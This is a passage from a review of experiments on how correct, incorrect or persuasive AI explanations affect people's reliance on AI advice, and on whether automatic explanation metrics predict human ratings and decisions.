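Only a few experiments have varied whether an AI's explanation is correct separately from whether its advice is right. In the bird study by Morrison and colleagues, 136 people each identified 12 birds from photographs. For each bird, they named the species on their own, clicked to see the AI's suggested species and explanation, and then gave a final answer. The AI's advice was either right or wrong, its explanation was either correct or incorrect, and every participant saw three birds for each of the four combinations.

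Sixty-nine participants read sentences from Hendricks and colleagues' explainer. The other 67 saw example images, the three training photographs whose extracted features were most similar to those of the new photograph. The researchers recruited mainly through birding and conservation groups, and tested everyone on six birds before the task. A clustering program then divided the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84% on the test, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

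The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on exactly half of them. It was right on 86% of the full set they chose from, so its ordinary users would see wrong advice much less often than the participants did. The researchers checked the explanations only against a bird guide, so the results concern whether the explanations were factually correct, not whether they were faithful to what had influenced the classifier.

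### Measuring reliance

Morrison and colleagues calculated relative AI reliance (switching from a wrong answer to right advice) and relative self-reliance (keeping a right answer against wrong advice) separately for correct and incorrect explanations. They named the difference deception of reliance:

deception of reliance = reliance with correct explanations − reliance with incorrect explanations

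Suppose people who were wrong at first switch to the right label 80% of the time when the explanation is correct and 60% when it is incorrect. The difference, 0.20, is the deception of reliance for AI reliance. If people who were right at first keep their answer against wrong advice 50% of the time when the explanation is correct and 60% when it is incorrect, the deception of reliance for self-reliance is −0.10. A positive value means people relied less appropriately when explanations were incorrect, and a negative value means they relied more appropriately. A combined score is the square root of the sum of the squared differences: √(0.20² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.22.

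The combined score can't be negative, so it will usually be above zero even if the explanations differ only by chance. It also doesn't show whether correct or incorrect explanations did more harm. The name is a little misleading too. If someone rejects a right label because they noticed a real error in its explanation, the measure counts this as deception.

### Results for sentences

The table shows how often participants named the right species. The first column of percentages is calculated from the improvements that Morrison and colleagues report.

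| Participants and explanations | Alone | With the AI | With the AI, correct explanations | With the AI, incorrect explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, sentences | 6.25% | 45.83% | 48.81% | 42.86% |
| Non-experts, example images | 8.33% | 43.00% | 49.33% | 36.67% |
| Experts, sentences | 48.17% | 56.91% | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| Experts, example images | 45.83% | 55.36% | Above 50% | Above 50% |

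Non-experts could hardly name any of the birds without help, so nearly all of their right answers came from following the AI. They would have scored 50% by accepting every label it gave. Experts and the AI together did better than either did alone, whether the explanations were correct or incorrect.

Incorrect sentences lowered the non-experts' accuracy by about six points. But the 28 non-experts who read sentences made only 168 decisions with each kind of explanation, so the gap is ten decisions. Morrison and colleagues report no significance test for it. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent suggests a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

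The reliance measures also show little effect. When non-experts were wrong at first and the label was right, they switched to the label only 3 points more often if the sentence was correct (p = .68). Their self-reliance is almost impossible to assess, because they were right at first in only 21 of 336 decisions, and only some of those came with wrong advice. Experts' self-reliance was 9 points higher with correct sentences, but this difference was not significant either (p = .41).

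One result for sentences did reach the usual significance threshold. In a regression of AI reliance, the effect of correctness depended on expertise (p = .05). Correct sentences increased acceptance of right advice more among non-experts than among experts. Morrison and colleagues take this as confirmation that correctness affects reliance. The evidence is weak, because the result only just reached the threshold, it was one of several tests, and the direct comparison for non-experts found almost no difference.

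The study also varied the tone of the explanations, from "definitely" and "clearly" to "might be" and "appears to be". Tone had no measurable effect on reliance, although 31 participants wrote that it should depend on how confident the AI was.

### Results for example images

Example images counted as correct if all three showed the species on the label, and as incorrect if at least two showed something else. Whether the images were correct mattered much more. When they were incorrect, non-experts switched to right labels 26 points less often (p = .01), and their accuracy was almost 13 points lower. By the same rough calculation as before, an accuracy gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

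Experts showed the opposite pattern when the label was wrong. They kept their right answer in 57% of cases with incorrect images, but in only 29% with correct ones. Seeing three photographs of the species named by the wrong label apparently made that label more convincing.

Some of the "incorrect" images were also useful evidence. The AI labeled a photograph of a Tennessee Warbler "Orange-crowned Warbler", but all three of its example images showed Tennessee Warblers. They counted as incorrect because they didn't match the label, even though they showed the correct species.

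Participants could notice many of the other errors just by looking. When the label was right and the images were incorrect, the three images were inconsistent in 90% of cases. By contrast, someone who reads that a Cerulean Warbler has a grey head must know the species to notice the mistake. The sentences were also so short and general that many would have fitted several species. This could explain why the correctness of sentences had so little effect, but Morrison and colleagues warn against comparing the two formats directly, because they contain different information.

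### What people learn from a wrong explanation

A person can make the right decision and still learn something false from the explanation. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Be Fooled* by taking the AI away. They had 160 people from the United States sort photographs of buildings by architectural style (Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian).

1. Participants read a description of each style and classified six buildings on their own.
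2. They classified 12 more in one of four randomly assigned groups of 40. One group had no help, one saw the AI's label, and the other two saw the label with either a correct or an incorrect explanation.
3. They classified another six buildings on their own.
4. They described and explained each style in their own words.

GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the label was always right. The incorrect explanations used features of the other two styles, but only ones that participants could see in the photograph. In an invented example, the AI might correctly label a building Art Nouveau and give its symmetrical front as the reason. The front is symmetrical, but symmetry is typical of Georgian buildings. Participants could not spot this error from the photograph alone, but they could reopen the descriptions of the styles at any time during the second step.

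The table shows the average results. The accuracy before the AI's help is calculated from the reported gains. The last column is a score for the written descriptions. An LLM graded them, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two people.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy during | Accuracy after | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
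| Label only | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Label and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Label and incorrect explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the AI was available, people with incorrect explanations made about 1.7 errors in 12 buildings, significantly more than the 0.9 made by people with correct explanations (p = .021). People with incorrect explanations did not do significantly worse than people who saw only the label (p = .293).

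Spitzer and colleagues use the term "misinformation effect", which in psychology means the way misleading information can distort a person's memory of an event. In their abstract, they extend it to people's later ability to do the task, but their data support this only weakly. After the AI was removed, the incorrect-explanation group scored 9 points below the correct-explanation group, but the difference was not significant (p = .085), and the groups had started almost 7 points apart. From the first test to the last, accuracy rose by 11.2 points with incorrect explanations and by 13.7 with correct ones, so people learned nearly as much either way. They may have learned mostly from the labels, which were always right.

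Spitzer and colleagues also emphasise how much accuracy fell once the AI was removed. It fell by 22.7 points after incorrect explanations and by 22.5 points after labels without explanations, so most of the drop came from losing an AI whose decisions were always correct.

The evidence for worse reasoning is somewhat stronger. People who had read incorrect explanations described the styles less accurately than those who had seen only labels (p = .046). They did not differ significantly from the correct-explanation group (p = .104) or the group without help (p = .241). Oddly, correct explanations didn't improve the descriptions compared with labels alone. The safest reading is that people understood the styles less well with incorrect explanations than with labels alone, but this rests on a single result just below the significance threshold.

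Incorrect explanations apparently didn't make participants much more suspicious of the AI. Average trust, on a 0–100% scale, was 47.1% with incorrect explanations and 48.8% with correct ones. But the study took only about 15 minutes, and people who rely on an AI for months would have more opportunity to notice its errors or come to believe them.

### Clinicians and chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, studied 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and the participant chose "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The AI was right in 70% of cases.

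Participants saw 20 images in each of four conditions: no explanation, a sentence, a saliency map, or both together. A saliency map is a feature attribution that colours the image regions that mattered most to the classifier. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, but all four used the same classifier.

Three radiologists rated the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The radiologists rated how correctly the explanation accounted for the finding in the image if the advice was right, and how correctly it identified features in the image relevant to the suggested finding if the advice was wrong. An explanation for wrong advice could therefore get a high rating. For example, the advice might suggest pneumonia in a patient who does not have it, and the explanation might point to a real shadow on the lung that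 could indicate pneumonia.

Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half. They call an explanation "insightful" if it is in the more correct half and the advice is right, or if it is in the less correct half and the advice is wrong. They call the rest "deceptive".

Averaged over all cases, none of the conditions differed significantly in accuracy. This average hid effects in opposite directions:

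- When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only a sentence were less accurate than those who saw a saliency map (by 6.2 points) or both (by 7.3 points).
- When the advice was wrong but the sentence was comparatively correct, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation.
- When the advice was right but the explanation was comparatively incorrect, sentences led to higher accuracy than saliency maps (by 6.6 points) or both (by 5.7 points).

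The simplest interpretation is that sentences made people agree with the AI more often, whether its advice was right or wrong. Participants agreed with the AI in 67.3% of cases with a sentence, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. More agreement helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong, so the two effects can cancel out.

With saliency maps, by contrast, participants seemed to respond to the quality of the explanation. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points when the map's correctness did not match that of the advice. Accuracy was highest when participants saw sentences and maps together and the explanation's correctness matched that of the advice. It was 6.3 points higher than without an explanation and 7.1 points higher than with sentences alone. Sentences alone were no better than no explanation, even when their correctness matched that of the advice.

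Some of these differences were no longer significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of matching combined explanations remained significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence for that benefit than for the size of the harm from sentences.

People's preferences did not reliably show which explanations helped them. Participants ranked the AI that gave sentences highest and the one that gave saliency maps lowest. They judged the saliency-map AI to be 17% less accurate on average, although the two were equally accurate. Sentences added about seven seconds to the 36 seconds people needed without an explanation, regardless of how correct the sentences were.

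### Persuasive explanations of wrong advice

The X-ray results suggest that an explanation can do harm by making wrong advice more convincing, even if most of the explanation is true. An early version of *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment on the selection of new ideas that is relevant to the same risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other screeners evaluated 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail each entry, and some received the recommendation with reasons.

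*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports results from a newer version. Recommendations alone improved people's decisions. Adding reasons made people follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. People became especially likely to follow recommendations to reject an entry, including entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers suggest that people read the persuasive text instead of checking the entry themselves.

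This experiment varied whether people received reasons, not whether the reasons were correct, so it can't show whether a false reason is worse than a true but one-sided one. A wrong recommendation is also harder to define here than a wrong bird label, because the standard is a panel's judgement, and experts can reasonably disagree about which health project deserves support.

*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes a study in which primary care physicians and laypeople looked at skin images, and reports that explanations may do more harm than good in some situations.

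But explanations don't always make people more compliant. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had 80 people guess whether old songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants then saw predictions supposedly made by an AI, and half the participants also saw explanations. A program, not a real model, chose the predictions so that half were wrong, and ChatGPT wrote each explanation around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. The explanations were therefore completely unfaithful, though much of their content about the songs could have been true.

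Fewer people followed the AI's suggestions in the group with explanations, yet this group reported more trust in the AI. Both results are uncertain. Before seeing any predictions, the group with explanations had already guessed 70% of the songs correctly, compared with 63% in the other group, and had spent more time on them, so its members may have had better reason to keep their answers. For trust, only 31 people completed the questionnaire.

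### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments that used incorrect or unfaithful explanations.

| Study | Participants | Task | Right advice | Fault in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | 136 people, most with some knowledge of birds | Name the species | 50% | Wrong features, or images of other species |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 160 people without special training | Choose one of three styles | 100% | Visible features that belong to another style |
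| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and medical students | Judge whether a finding is present | 70% | More or less incorrect clinical information |
| Spillner and colleagues | 80 people, aged 17 to 42 where known | Guess first or last place | 50% | No connection to the prediction |

How often the AI is right can by itself change whether incorrect explanations look harmful. Suppose an incorrect explanation makes people reject advice 10 percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, and each question has only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice chooses the right answer. If the AI is always right, accuracy falls by 10 points. If it is right 70% of the time, people lose 7 points of accuracy by rejecting right advice and gain 3 by rejecting wrong advice, a net loss of 4. If it is right half of the time, the gain and the loss cancel out.

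In Spitzer and colleagues' study, suspicion could therefore only worsen participants' decisions, while in the other studies it could also improve them. When these effects offset each other, an average over all cases can hide a strong reaction to incorrect explanations, which is a reason to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

The number of possible answers also matters. A clinician who rejects a wrong suggestion of pneumonia has already given the right answer, but a birder who rejects a wrong species still has to find the right one. Most non-experts in the bird study couldn't find it, so spotting wrong advice would rarely have helped them. Experts often could identify the right species, which may partly explain why they did better than the AI and non-experts didn't.

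Expertise also affects whether people notice the error, but only if it includes the relevant knowledge. Kayser and colleagues' participants knew how to read X-rays and still agreed too often with wrong advice when it came with a sentence. Morrison and colleagues' experts may have had too little to check because the sentences were so general. People reacted most clearly when they could compare an explanation with something in front of them, such as photographs of different species or a coloured region of an X-ray. This fits an earlier experiment with logic puzzles, cited by Spitzer and colleagues, in which explanations that did not match the advice also misled people. But being able to check an explanation isn't always enough, since Spitzer and colleagues' participants could look up the styles and still made some errors, apparently because they didn't look them up often enough.

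The two studies also differ in what counts as a correct explanation for wrong advice, and the two kinds of explanation could have opposite effects. In the bird study, a correct explanation fits the wrong label, so a mismatch with the photograph can expose the error. In the X-ray study, the radiologists gave high ratings to explanations that pointed to relevant things in the image, which makes the wrong advice harder to reject.

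The studies also differ in how well they isolate the effect of correctness. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned people to correct or incorrect explanations and drew the buildings for both groups from the same set, so the buildings are unlikely to account for a difference between the groups. Both Morrison and colleagues and Kayser and colleagues used explanations their models had produced, which is more realistic. But a model may write worse explanations for unusual birds or unclear X-rays, which people also find harder to judge. Kayser and colleagues' statistical model allows for differences in difficulty between images, but it can't completely separate the effect of a bad explanation from the effect of the kind of image that tends to get one.

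## Whether automatic scores predict human results

The experiments with birds, buildings and X-rays show how people responded to correct and incorrect explanations, but not whether automatic scores could have predicted those responses. Testing this requires automatic scores and human data for the same explanations. Few studies have both, and some of those collected only people's ratings of the explanations, not their decisions. It therefore matters both whether scores predict ratings and whether ratings predict how well people decide.

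### Seven metrics and 167 raters

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automatic metrics with people's ratings of counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to differ for the model to give another output. For example, a model might classify a mushroom as edible instead of poisonous if it did not smell fishy. Participants saw a table of the original and changed features with a brief description. The results therefore concern ratings of structured explanations, not decisions people made with the help of prose.

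The models being explained classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, people into seven levels of obesity, and patients as having heart disease or not. The researchers picked 85 explanations (30, 30 and 25 for the three tasks, respectively) that covered a wide range of metric values. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 of them, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants judged on a four-point scale whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers also averaged the five answers into a combined rating.

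| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | The number of features that change |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
| Closeness | The average distance from the changed input to its five nearest training examples |
| Diversity | How independent the changed features are of one another |
| Oracle score | The explained model's probability for the new class, multiplied by a second model's |
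| Trust score | The distance to the nearest other class, divided by the distance to the new class |
| Completeness | How much of the importance of the top five features, according to SHAP, belongs to features that change |

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating (r = 0.307), and it accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. If you picked two explanations at random, the one with the higher trust score would have the better rating roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

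The overall figures combine datasets with opposite patterns. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64), which Liedeker and colleagues take to mean that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, diversity, completeness and the trust score correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52), which they read as a preference for more comprehensive explanations. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. A developer with a new dataset would not know from these results whether to aim for high or low diversity.

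The direction of these preferences isn't entirely clear, because 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no" on the rating scale, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the numbers. If the researchers correlated the raw numbers, people liked explanations less when the trust score was high. Either way, the mushroom and obesity results point in opposite directions.

### Why combining metrics did not help

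Perhaps each metric captures a part of what people value, and several together would predict the ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of prediction model. They measured success on explanations that the prediction model had not seen:

R² = 1 − Σ (rating − predicted rating)² / Σ (rating − average rating)².

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and always guessing the average has an R² of about 0. Most of the models did worse than guessing the average. The mean R² was −1.253 for linear regression and −0.474 for random forests, which did best. The paper details one example, predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. The best random forest there reached 0.331 with three metrics, and adding more made it worse. That 0.331 probably overstates how well the model predicts satisfaction, since it is the best of 127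 attempts on 25 explanations.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that the metrics don't provide complementary information and are structurally mismatched with what people value. A simpler reason for their results may be the shortage of data. Each prediction model was trained on only 20 to 24 explanations, so with seven metrics it could easily fit accidental patterns. Adding a metric can then make predictions worse even if it contains some useful information. The combined ratings also differed little between explanations (standard deviation 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 4), which left little variation to predict.

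The researchers calculated that the study could reliably detect only correlations of 0.5 or more within a dataset. The study is therefore good evidence that none of these metrics can replace human raters, which was their main question, but weaker evidence that a combination could never be moderately useful.

Schuff and colleagues found a related pattern when they used factor analysis, which groups measurements that rise and fall together, to study question-answering systems. The scores for the answers were grouped with people's ratings of whether the answers were correct, but the researchers could not match any explanation score to a particular human rating. This may be because a factual question usually has one right answer, while an explanation can be good in several ways. The analysis covered only 15 systems.

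### Which explanations help people answer questions

Ratings don't show whether an explanation helped anyone. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, measured this directly. Five people answered a question, read a model's explanation without its answer, and then answered again. The researchers took the majority answer each time and sorted the explanations into three groups:

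- **Useful:** people were wrong before reading the explanation and right afterwards.
- **Not useful:** people were wrong afterwards.
- **Unsure:** people were right both times, so the explanation may have made no difference.

The table shows the results for StrategyQA, the yes-or-no questions that Hong and Roth also used. All three models are now very old.

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
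|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.0% | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% |
| T5-3B | 56.7% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% |
| T5-large | 67.0% | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% |

T5-large answered the most questions correctly but produced the fewest useful explanations. The "not useful" group includes both people who stayed wrong and people the explanation misled, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy changed overall.

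Two common automatic measures were almost unrelated to these groups. Knowing whether the model had answered the question correctly removed only 3.5% of the uncertainty about which group an explanation belonged to. The explanation's similarity to a human one, as measured by BERTScore, had a correlation ratio of 0.041 with the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two of the paper's examples suggest why checking an explanation's facts might not predict human results much better. One question is whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. GPT-3 or one of the T5 models explained that the Harlem Renaissance began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The first date is more than two centuries too early, but the explanation counted as useful because people switched to the right answer, "yes". Another question is whether the gods Apollo and Baldur share similar interests.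 The explanation was that Apollo is the god of the sun and the arts, and Baldur the god of light and peace. This is a fair description of both, but people still missed the right answer, which was also "yes".

Joshi and colleagues also had people judge eight properties of each explanation, such as whether it was grammatical, factually valid and concise, and whether it gave away the answer. No single property was a good predictor of whether a person ended up with the right answer. By their estimates, the odds of a right answer were about 16% higher if the explanation was factually valid, about 19% higher if it was concise, and about 16% lower if it contained new information.

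Pairs of properties were hardly better predictors. The most helpful pair was being grammatical and giving away the answer, but the uncertainty in its estimated effect was more than twice as large as the effect. The estimated chance of success exceeded 50% only for explanations with six of the eight properties, and then it was about 53%. The people who judged the properties often disagreed, so the true relationships may be stronger. But a developer would also need a program to detect these properties, which Joshi and colleagues consider an open problem.

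They had more success with a score called GEN-U, which tests what an explanation does for a reader. A language model takes the person's place and answers several related questions with and without the explanation. Each question scores

- 1 if the model was wrong without the explanation and right with it,
- 0 if it was right both times,
- −1 if it was wrong with the explanation.

GEN-U is the most common of these values. It reduced uncertainty about the human result by about 22%, far more than the model's accuracy did. After researchers trained T5-large with GEN-U as a reward, the share of useful explanations rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share of "not useful" ones fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. With 458 test questions, that is about nine more useful explanations and 18 fewer "not useful" ones, so the improvement could be partly chance.

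### Explanations that people rate as helpful

Even if a score predicted ratings perfectly, researchers would still need to know whether highly rated explanations lead to better decisions. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had 136 people judge whether an AI had correctly answered questions about short passages. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some participants saw the passage with important words highlighted, some saw a written explanation, and some saw no explanation.

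People found highlights made by other people clearly more helpful than those calculated with integrated gradients, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale. But they judged 72% of the answers correctly with the human highlights, 81% with integrated gradients and 79% without any highlights. These differences in accuracy could be due to chance, so they don't show that integrated gradients worked better, but the highlights people found more helpful did not clearly make their judgments more accurate.

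For sentences, however, people found the different kinds of explanation about equally helpful. Accuracy was 77% with explanations written by people, 68% with ChatGPT's and 73% with no explanation. Again, the differences were not significant.

Among the 106 participants who saw explanations, those who found them more helpful tended to do worse (r = −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI more (r = −0.38). This is partly due to the study's design, since participants recognised 95% of the AI's right answers but only 48% of its wrong ones, which gave suspicious participants an advantage. The correlation with helpfulness also doesn't show that helpful-looking explanations caused the errors, because careful readers may rate explanations lower when they notice more faults.

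Similarly, in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Schuff and colleagues, people preferred one of two decision aids but performed significantly better with the other.

### What a valid test of usefulness requires

Many datasets that researchers use to develop explanations are unsuitable for testing whether they help people. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, propose five requirements:

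- People would want the model's output for some real purpose.
- The inputs are ones that a deployed system could receive.
- The task takes people considerable effort, or they are bad at it.
- A mistake could do some harm. This matters mainly for studies of trust.
- The model is accurate enough to be worth consulting, but not so accurate that it could work alone.

One fact-checking dataset fails the second requirement because its inputs include a professional fact-checker's report on the claim, which wouldn't exist for a new claim. Of 53 datasets, 17 met the first three requirements, and only four of these also involved more than low risk and had no quality problems. For one of the four, the researchers' own model was too inaccurate to sensibly pair with a person.

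Joshi and colleagues avoided natural language inference, the task in e-SNLI, for a similar reason. People already do it better than models. Much of the evidence for automatic scores comes from e-SNLI, where a person would rarely need the AI's advice.

The experiment must also separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's advice. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recommend that participants commit to an answer before they see the explanation, and that the comparison group see the AI's prediction and its confidence. Their own participants, who had a background in law or administration, had seven minutes to check each claim about non-disclosure agreements and could answer "I don't know".

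The table compares three of the groups. The explanations were highlighted words and similar training examples, so this study doesn't test prose either.

| What participants saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| The same, with highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| The same, with training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% |

The explanations did not significantly improve decisions, and people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone in every group. The drop in the last column could easily be due to chance, since its percentages fit counts of about seven in 26, four in 27 and four in 26.

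A follow-up showed that errors in the official answers can distort measurements of human results. It used only claims that the AI had got wrong according to those answers. One of the researchers rechecked 29 of these claims and changed the official answer for 11, which raised the participants' F1 score from 34.9% to 79.4%. The increase is somewhat inflated because the researcher changed answers only in the participants' favor. Still, the official answers were least reliable for the claims that test whether people can catch an AI's mistakes.

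### The same average score with different results

Even a score that measures the correctness of explanations perfectly can fail to predict team accuracy. Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases, and 75 of its 100 explanations are correct. People follow the AI's advice when the explanation is correct. Otherwise they decide alone and are right 60% of the time. If all 75 correct explanations accompany right answers, the team is right in about 90 cases. If 20 of them accompany wrong answers, the team is right in only about 70, although the 75% score is the same.

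| | Wrong explanations accompany all 20 wrong answers and 5 right ones | Wrong explanations accompany 25 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions when people follow the AI | 75 of 75 | 55 of 75 |
| Right decisions when people decide alone | 15 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Correct explanations | 75% | 75% |

In the first system, a wrong explanation is a useful warning. In the second, it drives people away from good advice, while correct explanations make all 20 wrong answers convincing. The general rule in this example is

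team accuracy = (70 + w)%,

where w is the number of wrong answers that come with a wrong explanation. If explanation errors were equally common for right and wrong answers, w would be 5 and the team would reach 75%, which is less than the AI's accuracy alone.

An average score doesn't show this pairing, but a developer can easily report it. In the first system, 94% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones have a correct explanation. In the second, 69% of the right answers and all of the wrong ones do. Real systems can resemble the first. InstructGPT's explanations of the artificial puzzles were mostly true when its answers were right and false when they were wrong. In the X-ray study, sentences combined with saliency maps helped most when their correctness matched that of the advice.

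The example also assumes that people recognise every wrong explanation. Someone who recognises none of them would follow all the advice and be right 80% of the time with either system. Someone who recognises them all and is right 90% of the time alone would reach 97.5% with the first system and 77.5% with the second. The explanations' score is the same for all these readers, so it can't account for the differences between them. In the bird study, experts working alone were right much more often than non-experts. Replacing the reader with an LLM doesn't solve this, because LLMs can benefit from explanations much more than people do, as they did in Hong and Roth's experiment.

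How well a score predicts human results also depends on whether it measures factual correctness or faithfulness. Suppose a model overlooks the Husky in a photograph and answers that there isn't one. The explanation "There is no dog in the image" is false, but it is faithful to the model's reasoning, and anyone who looks at the photo will see the mistake. The explanation "There is no snow in the image" may be true but unfaithful, and a hurried user might accept it. A test of factual correctness would score the second explanation higher, although the first is more likely to lead the user to the right decision.

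Faithfulness doesn't guarantee better decisions either. If a model gives the right answer for a bad reason, a faithful explanation may persuade people to reject the answer. That would lower the accuracy of the person and model together, even though a developer would want to know about the bad reason.

### Scores as a first screen

Automatic scores can still be useful, because developers may have thousands of explanations and several versions of a system, and they can't test them all on people. *ExCritique* (2026) includes interviews with nine people who evaluate explanations. All nine described automatic judges and metrics as increasingly popular, and some found the scores hard to interpret or verify. One use of the scores was to filter out low-scoring explanations and decide which ones to look at. The interviewees' usual alternative was to sample examples, which one of them called "not very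 satisfactory".

Screening works best for faults that matter regardless of what the reader knows. A program can flag two explanations that contradict each other, or a reason that doesn't support the advice. ICE can identify attributions that do no better than random words, which gives developers good reason to discard them before recruiting participants. A high score is less useful than a low one, because it shows only that an explanation avoided the faults the program looks for. Developers should also read a random sample of the high-scoring explanations, especially those that accompany wrong answers, and test the remaining systems with people.

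Screening explanations for factual errors will sometimes remove one that would have helped. A fact-checker would reject the explanation about Al Capone, even though it led people to the right answer. That loss seems acceptable, because the explanation may also have led some of them to believe that the Harlem Renaissance began in the 1600s.
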